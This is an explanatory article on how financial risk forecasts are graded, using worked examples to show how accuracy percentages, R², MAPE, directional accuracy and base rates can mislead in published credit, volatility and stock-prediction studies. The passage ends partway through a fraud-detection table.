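# Accuracy and R² as measures of financial risk forecasts

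## Financial risk forecasts and the numbers used to grade them

A financial risk forecast estimates how large a financial loss might be or how likely it is. Banks use these forecasts to price loans and decide how much capital to hold. Fund managers use them to decide how much of an asset to own, and supervisors use them to check whether a bank could survive a bad year. Most forecasts come from statistical models, and more and more come from machine learning. The people who build the models usually publish a number that grades the forecasts.

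Financial risk forecasts are often graded by accuracy, a percentage that can be calculated in several ways. *Energy supply chain financial risk* (Wan and Jiang, 2026) reports an early-warning accuracy of 96.2% for its neural network. Another common grade is R², which compares a model's errors with those of a much cruder forecast. It equals 1 when every forecast is exactly right and 0 when the model does no better than the crude one. *Construction of an International Trade Financial Risk Assessment and Prediction Model* (Liu, 2026) reports an R² of 0.9670 for a model that scores the financial risk of cross-border trade.

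Neither figure means much to someone who doesn't know what the model forecasts, and "financial risk" covers quantities that behave very differently.

### What risk models forecast

Volatility is how widely an asset's returns scatter around their average, usually stated as a standard deviation. Suppose a model forecasts a volatility of 2% for a share tomorrow. If the share's returns follow a bell curve centred near zero, the price should move by less than 2%, up or down, on about two out of three such days. By tomorrow evening the analyst will know the return, say −0.7%, but not the volatility, which nobody can observe directly.

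Value at risk (VaR) expresses the same kind of uncertainty as an amount of money. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international capital standards for banks, defines VaR in *Calculation of RWA for market risk* as "a measure of the worst expected loss" over a given horizon at a given confidence level. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the base for capital requirements. The wording of the definition can mislead, because losses can exceed VaR. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence means the bank should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred.

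The figures are higher at the largest banks. JP Morgan's trading VaR averaged $128 million over one second quarter, according to *VAR doubles at JP Morgan in Q2*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. An exceedance is a day when the loss is larger than the forecast VaR. JP Morgan had two in a quarter with 65 trading days, according to another Risk.net article, *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*. The losses exceeded the forecast by as much as 50% and triggered the bank's first capital add-on in three years.

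Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on the days beyond VaR, so it reflects the size of those losses. Suppose a bank's five worst days out of 500, the worst 1%, brought losses of $10.5 million, $11 million, $12 million, $14 million and $27.5 million. The 99% VaR is around $10 million, just below the smallest of these losses, while the expected shortfall is their average, $15 million. The Basel Committee's standards, published by the Bank for International Settlements, require banks to compute expected shortfall at the 97.5% level for their capital requirements, which means averaging over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

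Lenders need other forecasts. The Basel Committee, in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), splits the loss a bank should expect on its loans into three factors:

Expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × loss given default

Probability of default is the average percentage of borrowers in a rating grade who default within a year. Exposure at default is the amount outstanding when a borrower defaults, and loss given default is the share of that amount the bank doesn't recover. A $1 million loan with a 2% probability of default and a 40% loss given default has an expected loss of 0.02 × $1,000,000 × 0.40, or $8,000. The actual loss is zero if the borrower repays and about $400,000 if the borrower defaults.

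Regulation limits some of these inputs, whatever a bank's model predicts. Under the version of the Basel Committee's *IRB* (internal ratings-based) *approach* that takes effect in November 2028, a bank must assume a default probability of at least 0.05% for every borrower that is not a government. Banks that do not estimate their own loss shares must use fixed ones for loans without recognised collateral: 40% for senior claims on ordinary companies, 45% for senior claims on banks and other financial firms, and 75% for subordinated claims, meaning debts that rank behind others. Banks with permission to use their own estimates replace the fixed shares with forecasts, which then have to be graded.

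A composite risk score combines several indicators into one number, often on a fixed scale. Liu, for instance, describes a creditworthiness score that combines repayment history, overdue balances and default rates. A lender can observe whether a borrower defaults and how much of a loan it lost, but it can't observe a composite score's "true" value, because that value is defined by the formula used to calculate it.

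### Targets, benchmarks and samples

The target is the quantity that a model forecasts, such as tomorrow's volatility or the share of a loan that the bank will lose. A benchmark forecast is a simple forecast of the same target, used for comparison. The past average is often good enough. Zero is a natural choice for daily returns, and the no-change forecast, which repeats the last observed value, suits targets that move slowly.

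In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) treats testing against reasonable alternatives as the foundation of evaluation. Benchmarks can be hard to beat. According to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, Morlidge found in 2014 that half of the forecasts across a number of businesses were no better than the no-change forecast. The chapter is about forecasting product demand, so the proportion may not carry over to risk forecasts, but they should also be compared with a benchmark.

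A score is in-sample if it comes from the data used to fit the model, and out-of-sample if it comes from later data that wasn't used to fit it. A flexible model can fit quirks specific to its training data, so Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of their forecasting textbook, hold that a model's accuracy can be judged only by its performance on new data. The out-of-sample score can still be the better one, because some stretches of data are easier to forecast than others. Hyndman's course slides, *Forecasting in R*, include a method whose typical error is 52.56 on the training data and 35.10 on the test data.

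The last term, regime, means a stretch of time in which a market's average, variability and relationships stay roughly stable. New data from the same regime are an easier test of a forecast than data from a new one. JP Morgan's average VaR rose 125% in one quarter, from about $57 million to $128 million. VaR depends on both market conditions and the bank's positions, so the market may have entered a new regime, the bank may have taken bigger positions, or both.

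### The formulas

Write y for an outcome, ŷ for the forecast of it, ȳ for the average of the outcomes and n for the number of cases. The error of one forecast is y − ŷ. The usual summaries are:

- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|
- Textbook R²: R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Squared error and absolute error are both loss functions, which turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Squared error penalizes a miss of 10 a hundred times as much as a miss of 1, while absolute error penalizes it ten times as much. People prefer to quote root mean squared error (RMSE) rather than mean squared error (MSE) because RMSE is in the same units as the target.

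Here are five defaulted loans, with invented figures for the share of each that the lender lost.

| Loan | Share lost | Forecast | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |

The squared errors add up to 0.025, so the MSE is 0.005 and the RMSE about 0.071. The MAE is 0.06. R² compares the model's squared errors with those of a crude forecast, which here predicts the average loss share, 0.40, for every loan. The crude forecast's squared errors add up to 0.20, so R² is 1 − 0.025/0.20, or 0.875. The model's total squared error is therefore 87.5% lower than the crude forecast's.

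In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, the best possible R² is 1.0 and a model that always predicts the average outcome scores 0.0, according to the documentation of *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*. A model that does worse than the average scores below zero. The function calculates this average from the outcomes being tested, so no forecaster could have known it beforehand. A different benchmark would give a different R².

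Dividing both sums in the R² formula by n gives a more useful form:

R² = 1 − MSE / variance of the target

Anyone who has the MSE and the R² can work out the target's variance, which is MSE / (1 − R²). For the five loans, the variance is 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.2.

### A trade-finance model with an R² of 0.9670

Liu's paper, published in February 2026 in the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications*, is about the financial risk of international trade, with an emphasis on China. It is a convenient example because its layout is typical.

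The data come from Kaggle, a website for sharing data sets. The key variables Liu lists are trade volume, interest rate, GDP growth, debt-to-equity ratio, inflation, credit rating and payment defaults. Liu fills the missing values (five trade volumes, two interest rates and four loan amounts) with averages or medians and rescales each numerical input to run from 0 to 1.

The inputs then go into two models. A deep neural network, which passes them through layers of simple computing units, captures nonlinear patterns. A linear regression, which adds them up with a fixed weight on each, keeps the result interpretable. The regression weights are 0.431 for trade volume, 0.294 for the interest rate and 0.182 for loan tenure, while inflation, at 0.003, drops out. The final risk score is a weighted average of the two models' outputs. The weight depends on how each model performs on validation data,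 but Liu does not report its value.

Liu randomly assigns 70% of the data to training, 15% to validation (choosing the model's settings) and 15% to the final test. Liu also describes cross-validation, which repeats the fitting on different slices of the data, but reports no scores from it. The published results are an R² of 0.9670, an RMSE of 0.0408, an MAE of 0.0322 and an MSE of 0.0017. Liu interprets the R² to mean that the model explained 96.7% of the target's variance, and calls the model's accuracy high but reports no accuracy percentage.

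These four numbers hold less than four numbers' worth of information. The MSE is just the square of the RMSE, 0.0408² = 0.00166, rounded. The R² adds only the spread of the target:

variance = 0.00166 / (1 − 0.9670) = 0.00166 / 0.033 ≈ 0.050

The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.22. This fits a score that runs from 0 to 1, which appears to be the scale, though Liu does not state it. Scores spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of 0.29. Always forecasting the average score would give an RMSE of about 0.22, compared with the model's 0.041. Given the standard deviation, the RMSE and the R² can each be calculated from the other.

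Even the MAE adds little to the RMSE, because the MAE is 0.79 of the RMSE here, close to the roughly 0.80 expected for normally distributed errors. This is consistent with Liu's description of the errors as nearly symmetric around zero.

It is harder to tell which quantity the 0.22 spread refers to. Liu calls the network's output a risk score in one place and the probability of financial risk in another, and fits the linear regression to "the financial risk score". Liu does not explain where the true scores used to measure the model's errors came from. Liu writes that risk flags may be set by thresholds, such as a debt-to-equity ratio above 2 or a credit score below 600, but does not connect those flags to the target.

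Liu also reports no benchmark forecast. In the introduction, Liu promises far better results than those of traditional methods, but the results section has no score for any other model, not even for the linear regression or the neural network alone. The paper gives no dates for the data, and Liu leaves the modelling of dependence over time to future work.

Before deciding what 0.9670 is worth, a reader would want to find out:

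- How someone produced the target score. If it is a formula applied to the same inputs that the model receives, a high R² shows that the model has recovered the formula.
- What period the score refers to. It could describe next year's risk or the risk at the moment of the inputs, and only the first would be a forecast in the ordinary sense.
- How many cases there are, over which years, and whether a case is a company, a country or a month.
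- Which part of the data produced the four figures. Liu does not say whether they come from the training, validation or test portion.
- What the simple alternatives score on the same cases: the past average, the last observed value, the linear regression by itself.
- Whether the random split put later cases in the training data and earlier ones in the test, and whether the rescaling and the filled-in averages used the test cases as well.
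- How large the errors are on the high-risk cases. Liu notes that these are usually rare in trade data, and an average over all cases can hide them.

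## What "accuracy" means for a forecast that is a number

A forecast that a borrower will default is either right or wrong, but a forecast that the lender will lose 35% of a loan is almost never exactly right, because the loss might be 34% or 40%. Giving such forecasts an accuracy percentage requires a rule that turns errors into a score, and the result depends heavily on the rule. For the five defaulted loans in the previous section, the forecasts of the share lost missed by 0.10, 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, and had an R² of 0.875.

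| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% minus the average percentage error | 73% |
| 100% minus the sum of the errors divided by the sum of the loss shares | 85% |
| Share of forecasts within 0.04 of the outcome | 20% |
| Share of forecasts within 0.05 of the outcome | 60% |
| Share of forecasts within 0.10 of the outcome | 100% |
| Share on the correct side of a loss of 0.38 | 80% |
| Share on the correct side of a loss of 0.45 | 100% |

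Some papers report a percentage accuracy without explaining how they calculated it. Ojo and Okafor (2024), in *Forecasting Nigerian Equity Stock Returns Using Long Short-Term Memory Technique*, report 98% accuracy for the share price of GTBank, a Nigerian bank, but never define accuracy. If accuracy means R², then MSE / (1 − accuracy) gives the variance of the share price, which should be the same for every model. Using the figures in their tables, this variance for GTBank is 52.0 for their main model, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is a neural network designed for sequences, and 52.5 for a plainer neural network. For Zenith Bank, it is 11.8 for both. Another network's figures don't fit this pattern, but the LSTM's 98% is almost certainly an R² of 0.98.

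### 100% minus the average percentage error

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the outcome and averages the results:

MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |y − ŷ| / |y|

Subtracting the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) from 100% gives an "accuracy". If a stock index moves 0.7% on an average day, up or down, a forecast of no change is off by each day's move, so its MAPE is about 0.7% and its accuracy about 99.3%. A perfect forecast would score 100%, so a model can improve on the no-change forecast by at most 0.7 of a percentage point. A model with 99.4% accuracy has an error one seventh smaller than the no-change forecast's.

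Shortening the horizon raises accuracy further. If the index's moves are independent, their typical size grows with the square root of the horizon. The same no-change forecast would then be about 97% accurate a month ahead and 99.96% accurate a minute ahead.

The no-change forecast is also hard to beat on prices. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) simulated a random walk, a series in which every step is pure noise. The no-change forecast had an RMSE of 0.96, compared with 0.98 to 1.01 for three machine learning methods. Hewamalage et al. argue that stock prices and exchange rates are close enough to random walks that nobody can judge a complex model without comparing it with the no-change forecast.

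Many studies don't compare their model with a no-change forecast, which repeats the last price. *Designing an LSTM-Based Model for Financial Asset Forecasting Using Machine Learning* (Yachou, Abahman and Hakimi, 2026) forecasts Apple's next closing share price with a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 3.03%, or 97% accuracy if accuracy is 100% minus the MAPE. It reports errors of 5.70% for ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates a series from its own past, and 4.80% for support vector regression, an older machine learning method. A no-change forecast would have had a larger error than the LSTM only if Apple's shares had moved by more than about 3% on an average day. That implies volatility of around 60% a year, roughly twice what is normal for Apple, so the LSTM probably did worse than the no-change forecast.

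Another LSTM study, *Advanced Stock Market Prediction Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2025), reports a MAPE of 2.72% on Apple stock and presents it as better than ARIMA's 20.66%. The ARIMA figure comes from a different paper and a different stock, Maruti.

A low MAPE on prices is also weak evidence that a model can predict which way the price will go. Khubiyev and Semenov (2025), in *Multimodal Stock Price Prediction*, forecast the next day's return on Russian shares and then applied it to the last closing price, so their forecast starts close to the right price whatever return the model predicts. For the index that moves 0.7% on an average day, a model that forecast a 0.1% move in the wrong direction every day would have a MAPE of about 0.8%, or 99.2% accuracy.

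### Outcomes near zero and forecasts that are too low

MAPE can become very large when outcomes are small. The forecasts for loans A and E both missed by 0.10, but the error counts as 100% for loan A, which lost 0.10, and 14% for loan E, which lost 0.70. If loan A had lost 0.01 and the forecast had missed by the same amount, the error would count as 1,000%, and the accuracy of all five forecasts would be minus 107%. If the lender had recovered everything on loan A, MAPE would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

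*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares a Google forecasting model with classical methods on simulated data, including one kind of series in which zeros are common. MAPE was undefined for every series of that kind, so the case on which the error measures disagreed most dropped out of the comparison. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a milder problem with data on bicycle hire. An error of about 14 bicycles is minor in busy periods but a large percentage of hires in quiet periods, which therefore dominate the MAPE.

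Daily returns are the extreme case. A forecast of zero has an error of exactly 100% for every non-zero return. It is equivalent to forecasting no change in the price, so the same forecast is 99.3% accurate for the index and 0% accurate for its return.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that percentage errors also need a scale with a real zero. Many composite risk scores don't have one. An error of 20 points on a credit score of 600 is 3.3%. If the lender subtracted 300 points from every score, the same error would be 6.7%.

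One fix is to divide the sum of the errors by the sum of the outcomes, which gives the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE). For the five loans, WAPE is 0.30/2.00, or 15%. If loan A had lost 0.01 instead of 0.10 and its error had stayed the same, WAPE would have risen only to 16%.

MAPE has a separate fault that matters more for risk, which is that it favors forecasts that are too low when the outcome is uncertain. If tomorrow's volatility is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, a forecast of 1% has an expected percentage error of 25%, while a forecast of 1.5%, the average outcome, has an expected error of 37.5%.

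| Forecast | Error if volatility is 1% | Error if volatility is 2% | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.5% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) can give the best score to a model that always predicts the calm outcome. An error of a given size is a larger percentage of a small outcome than of a large one, so a model scores better by being right about the small outcomes and wrong about the large ones than the reverse. If forecasts can't be negative, one that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage. A developer who picks a volatility model by its MAPE will therefore tend to pick one that understates risk.

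*A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) disputes this criticism, arguing that MAPE is fair because its penalty grows equally on both sides of the observed value. That is true for a fixed outcome. If volatility turns out to be 2%, forecasts of 1% and 3% both have an error of 50%. The problem in the table arises because the forecaster doesn't know the outcome in advance. The same paper objects to the "symmetric" version (sMAPE), which divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome, because it favours forecasts that are too high. For a volatility of 2%, a forecast of 1% has an error of 67%, while a forecast of 3% has an error of 40%.

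### Tolerance bands

With a tolerance band, a forecast counts as correct if it lands within a set distance of the outcome. The accuracy depends largely on the distance chosen. For the five loans, widening the band from 0.04 to 0.05 raises accuracy from 20% to 60%, and a band of 0.10 raises it to 100%.

The no-change forecast does well here too. If the index's daily moves average 0.7% in size and follow a bell curve, the forecast is within 1% of the next close on about 75% of days and within 2% on about 98%. A band makes sense when someone outside the modelling team sets it beforehand for a practical reason. For example, a treasurer might hold enough spare cash to absorb a 5% forecast error. If the developer sets the band after seeing the errors, the accuracy means very little.

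### Directional accuracy

Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the sign of the change right. For a price, a forecast usually counts as a hit when it and the outcome are on the same side of the last price.

When prices rise more often than they fall, a model that predicts their direction should be compared with a rule that predicts a rise every day. If an index rises on 54% of days, that rule is right 54% of the time without using any data, so a model with 53% accuracy over the same period does worse. Papers often use 50% as the baseline instead, because a coin flip gets half the directions right.

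The floor also changes with the market. *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model* (2026) tests a chart pattern used by traders of Nasdaq futures. The pattern's signal for a fall was right 59.0% of the time in 2022, when the market was falling, and 30–37% of the time in the recovery of 2023–2025.

In the abstract of *Deep learning for financial forecasting and strategic business optimisation in enterprises*, Dong and Xu (2025) report a directional accuracy of 74.3% for a hybrid neural network. Their benchmark, ARIMA, scored 55.4%. They report neither the share of rises in the test period nor the score of a model that always predicts a rise. Yachou and colleagues call their 68% accuracy for Apple a substantial improvement on the 50% expected from random predictions. *An Advanced Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Stock Price Prediction*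 (2025) also compares its 63.5% accuracy with guessing, and reports a second figure of 79.05% for the test period.

These scores look very high beside the results of one of the largest tests of return forecasts. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) forecast the daily returns of US shares over 23 years, and even strong models got the direction right only about 51% of the time. They also report accuracy separately for up days and down days, which makes it easy to spot a model that always predicts a rise, since it scores 100% on up days and 0% on down days.

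A high score can also come from the information the model has when it makes the forecast. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, forecasts whether a fund that tracks the S&P 500 will close above the previous day's close. The best model, a logistic regression, was right on 71.09% of days, against 52.57% for always predicting a rise. But it makes its forecast after the market opens, with the opening price as an input. If the fund opens 0.5% higher, it has to lose that whole gain by the close for the day to count as a fall. Chen warns that the result is not equivalent to a forecast made before trading starts. The benchmarks don't include the obvious baseline of predicting a rise whenever the fund opens higher.

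Chen also reports accuracy on only the days when a model forecasts a large move. Another model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was right on 58.4% of all 799 days. On the 154 days when it predicted a move of at least 1%, it was right 72.7% of the time. With a threshold of 3.5%, it was right on all three days, which would happen one time in eight by flipping a coin.

For volatility, even 50% is far too low a benchmark for directional accuracy. Suppose a daily measure of volatility varies around a stable median, with each day independent of the last. After a high day the next is probably lower, and after a low day it is probably higher. A forecast that always equals the median therefore gets the direction of the next day's change right 75% of the time on average. Real volatility comes in clusters, so the figure will differ, but the benchmarks should include the past average or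 median.

### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, devised a test of whether a model has any skill at predicting direction. It compares the hit rate with the rate expected if forecasts and outcomes were independent. Here are invented results for 250 days, of which 54% were up days.

| | Index rose | Index fell | Total |
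|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a rise | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Model predicted a fall | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 135 | 115 | 250 |

The steps follow the formula in the documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library for the Python language:

1. Find the hit rate: P = (90 + 55)/250 = 0.58.
2. Find the hit rate expected by chance. The index rose on 54% of days and the model predicted a rise on 60%, so P* = 0.54 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.40 = 0.508.
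3. Find the variance of the hit rate: V = P*(1 − P*)/n = 0.508 × 0.492/250 = 0.00100.
4. Find the variance of P*, which also comes from the sample: W = [(2 × 0.54 − 1)² × 0.60 × 0.40 + (2 × 0.60 − 1)² × 0.54 × 0.46]/250 = 0.00005.
5. Divide the gap by its standard error: S = (P − P*)/√(V − W) = 0.072/0.0309 = 2.33.
6. Compare S with the standard normal distribution. Without skill, it would exceed 1.64 about 5% of the time and 2.33 about 1% of the time.

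The model passes. The full formula has one more very small term in W, which would make S 2.34.

The test does not measure whether the model beats the rule of always predicting a rise. Their predictions differ only on the 100 days when the model predicted a fall. The model was right on 55 of those days and the rule on 45. A fair coin would be right on at least 55 of 100 days about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence for using the model instead of the rule. The test cannot be applied to the rule itself, because S becomes zero divided by zero.

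The test also assumes that one day's direction is independent of the next. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, warn that when outcomes come in runs, the test tends to find skill where there is none. Monthly returns calculated every day have this problem, because consecutive returns cover mostly the same days. Since S is almost exactly √n times the correlation between the forecast and actual directions, they propose regressing one on the other and using standard errors that allow for the runs. A model chosen as the best of many can also pass the test by luck, which is a matter for backtesting.

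### Cutting a score at a threshold

Many risk models produce a number that someone then compares with a threshold. For example, a lender rejects applicants who score below 600, or a risk manager raises an alarm when the forecast loss is above $10 million. Accuracy is then the share of cases that the model put on the correct side of the threshold.

With the alarm at $10 million, three days might look like this:

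| Forecast loss | Actual loss | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.9 million | $10.1 million | $0.2 million | Wrong |
| $9.9 million | $100 million | $90.1 million | Wrong |
| $11 million | $100 million | $89 million | Right |

A near miss and a disaster count the same, and a forecast that was $89 million too low counts as a success. Directional accuracy has the same weakness, since it cuts the change at zero. Suppose a share gains 0.1% on nine days and loses 5% on the tenth. A model that always predicts a rise is 90% accurate, and an investor who follows it loses about 4%. (If the event is rare, a model can score even higher by never predicting it.)

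Directional accuracy ignores the size of the errors, which also makes it harder to tell models apart. Chen compared XGBoost with a random forest, another method that combines decision trees, on the same days. The random forest had smaller squared errors (p < 0.001). Its directional accuracy was also higher, at 61.20% against 58.45%, but that difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.076).

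The accuracy ratio used in credit scoring, also called the Gini coefficient, is easily confused with accuracy. It measures discrimination, meaning how well a score ranks borrowers who default as riskier than those who repay. If each defaulter is paired with each borrower who repaid, the ratio is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. For example, if two borrowers with default probabilities of 8% and 3% default, and three with 4%, 2% and 1% repay, five of the six pairs are in the right order. The accuracy ratio is then 5/6 − 1/6, or 67%. Random scores would get about zero, not 50%. Halving all five probabilities would leave the ratio at 67%, even though the lender would then expect half as many defaults, so the ratio doesn't measure calibration. It also doesn't require a threshold.

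### When a single percentage is good enough

Percentage errors are easy to understand and compare. A manager who has never heard of RMSE can understand "3% out on average", and the figure doesn't depend on the currency or the share price. *Forecasting stock prices using long short-term memory involving attention approach* says that many financial researchers prefer MAPE because it shows the gap between forecast and outcome clearly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026) adds that when prices rise a lot over a long period, squared or absolute errors give most of the weight to the recent years, when prices are higher, while MAPE also counts the early ones. MAPE works for share prices because they stay well away from zero, but it still needs to be shown next to the MAPE of a no-change forecast.

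Directional accuracy is the right measure when the decision is yes or no. Cook's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* compares two artificial forecasts of the same 100 values. One has a mean squared error of 11.22 and fails the Pesaran-Timmermann test with a score of 0.75. The other has a mean squared error of 44,557.97 and scores 10.05, the highest possible with 100 cases, which means it got every direction right. A trader who bets a fixed amount on a rise or a fall should prefer the second forecast, despite its much larger errors. Cook also cites a 1991 study by Leitch and Tanner, which found that profits were more closely related to directional accuracy than to the usual measures of error.

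A trader who uses the forecast to decide how much to bet would be ruined by it. So would a bank that sets its capital by a forecast loss, because it needs the size of the loss to be right. Even for a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy percentage treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. With the loan terms from the previous section, a lender that approves a $1 million loan to a borrower who defaults loses about $400,000. If it turns away a good borrower, it loses only the profit on the loan, perhaps $20,000. The first mistake costs twenty times as much as the second, so the lender should count them separately and multiply each count by its cost.

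## Base rates and the accuracy of warnings about rare losses

Most borrowers repay their loans, most card payments are legitimate, and most years pass without a banking crisis. A model meant to warn about the exceptions can get a very high accuracy by never giving a warning. To interpret its accuracy, a reader needs the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the test data. For example, if fewer than 3.8% of Wan and Jiang's cases were bad, a model that never gave a warning would have a higher accuracy than their early-warning accuracy of 96.2%.

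### Ten thousand loans

Suppose 2% of a lender's 10,000 loans default. A model flags 70% of the loans that default and 5% of those that don't. The right-hand column shows the same model in a year when 6% default.

| | 2% default | 6% default |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults flagged | 140 | 420 |
| Defaults missed | 60 | 180 |
| Good loans flagged | 490 | 470 |
| Good loans not flagged | 9,310 | 8,930 |
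| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy of never flagging a loan | 98% | 94% |

In both years, the model is less accurate than never flagging a loan, but the lender should still use it. Under the loan terms from the earlier sections, a default costs about $400,000 and turning away a good borrower costs about $20,000. In the 2% year, approving everyone would cost $80 million in defaults. Rejecting the flagged loans would cost $33.8 million, with $24 million from the 60 missed defaults and $9.8 million from turning away 490 good borrowers.

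Compared with never flagging, each correct flag adds one to the number of loans the model classifies correctly, and each wrong flag subtracts one. Flagging therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the flags are right. For this model, that would happen if more than about 6.7% of the loans defaulted.

Several other measures keep the two kinds of mistake apart or weigh them differently:

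- Recall is the share of defaults that the model flags: 140/200, or 70%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good loans that the model flags: 490/9,800, or 5%. *Ten quick tips for machine learning in computational biology* uses the name "fallout" for it.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 140/630, or 22%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of good loans that the model leaves alone: (70% + 95%)/2, or 82.5%. Some papers, including *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*, use the name "macro-accuracy".
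- The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen default has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good loan, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The accuracy ratio in the previous section is twice the AUC minus one.
- The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the flags and the defaults. It is 0 for random flags and 1 for perfect ones.

If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong flags, FN is the number of missed defaults and TN is the number of good loans left alone, the formula for the Matthews coefficient is:

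(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here are the same measures when 2%, 6% and 50% of loans default.

| Measure | 2% | 6% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| AUC of the flags | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Precision | 22% | 47% | 93% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

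Recall is measured only on loans that default and the false-alarm rate only on loans that don't, so neither depends on the default rate. The same is true of measures calculated from these two alone. Precision, the share of flags that are right, does depend on the default rate because flagged loans include both kinds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of default multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, which is 14 for this model. At a 2% default rate, the odds are 2/98 × 14 = 0.29, so 22% of flags are right. At 6%, they are 6/94 × 14 = 0.89, so 47% are right.

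The flags became twice as reliable between the two years, although the model did not change. A lender that tracks precision could easily mistake a rise in defaults for an improvement in its model.

This comparison assumes that only the mix of good and bad borrowers changes. In a recession, many borrowers who will still repay their loans lose income and look riskier, so the false-alarm rate may also rise.

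A lender can also miss defaults by basing its threshold on a past default rate. Stelzer (2022) compared 23 credit-scoring methods in *Predicting credit default probabilities using machine learning techniques*, choosing each threshold so that the share of loans classified as good in the test data matched the share of good loans in the training data. A lender that followed this rule after the 2% year would flag 200 loans in the 6% year, so it could catch at most 200 of the 600 defaults.

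### Credit studies with 95% to 99% accuracy

*Credit Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Chang, Sivakulasingam and colleagues, 2024) lists the accuracies of ten earlier studies in a table, ranging from 82% to 99.5%. The table doesn't include the share of borrowers who defaulted in each study, so the accuracies can't be compared.

Sometimes a reader can work out the missing base rate. The 99.5% accuracy is for a neural network that Sun and Vasarhelyi built in 2018 to predict credit card delinquency. Chang and colleagues also quote its precision, 0.8502, and its F score, 0.7064. If this is the usual F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), then recall is about 60%. For every 100 delinquent customers, the network missed about 40 and wrongly flagged about 11 good ones, roughly 50 mistakes in all. Those mistakes are 0.5% of all customers, so about 1% of customers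 must be delinquent. Never flagging anyone would therefore have been about 99% accurate. The network made about half as many mistakes as that, a real improvement, though it still missed two in five delinquent customers.

*AI-Powered Predictive Analytics for Financial Risk Management in U.S. Markets* (Hossan, Riipa and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 95.93% for a combination of two machine learning methods, CatBoost and a support vector machine. The counts in the paper are consistent with a test set of 4,000 loan applications, of which 74.6% belong to the larger class, so the model is much more accurate than always choosing that class would be. However, it predicts whether the loan was approved, not whether the borrower repaid it. Its accuracy therefore measures how well it reproduces approval decisions, including any bad ones.

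Hossan and colleagues prefer the combined model to CatBoost alone, which had an accuracy of 95.85%. The two models' accuracy differs by only three loans out of 4,000. CatBoost alone ranked the applications better, with an AUC of 0.99 compared with 0.95 for the combined model.

Chang and colleagues' best model was 99.4% accurate at classifying credit card customers as "good" or "bad". A bad customer was at least 60 days late with a payment. The test set had about 7,400 customers of each kind, so always predicting "good" would be 50% accurate on it. Nearly all of its bad customers were artificial. Among the real customers, 1.3% were bad, and always predicting "good" would be 98.7% accurate.

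### Test sets with artificial defaults

A model that learns from very few defaults may rarely predict one. SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, is a popular remedy. It picks a real default, finds another with similar characteristics and adds an artificial default whose characteristics lie between theirs. A developer can repeat this until half of the training data are defaults.

This can be a reasonable way to train a model, although Stelzer found that simpler ways of changing the mix gave better results. It is unsuitable for testing a model, because the lender's real customers won't be half defaulters.

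*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) compares the original test set, which has 123 frauds and 71,079 legitimate payments, with a balanced one that has 71,079 of each. A hypothetical model might flag 90% of frauds and 2% of legitimate payments on both.

| | Balanced test set | Original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 63,971 | 111 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 1,422 | 1,422 |
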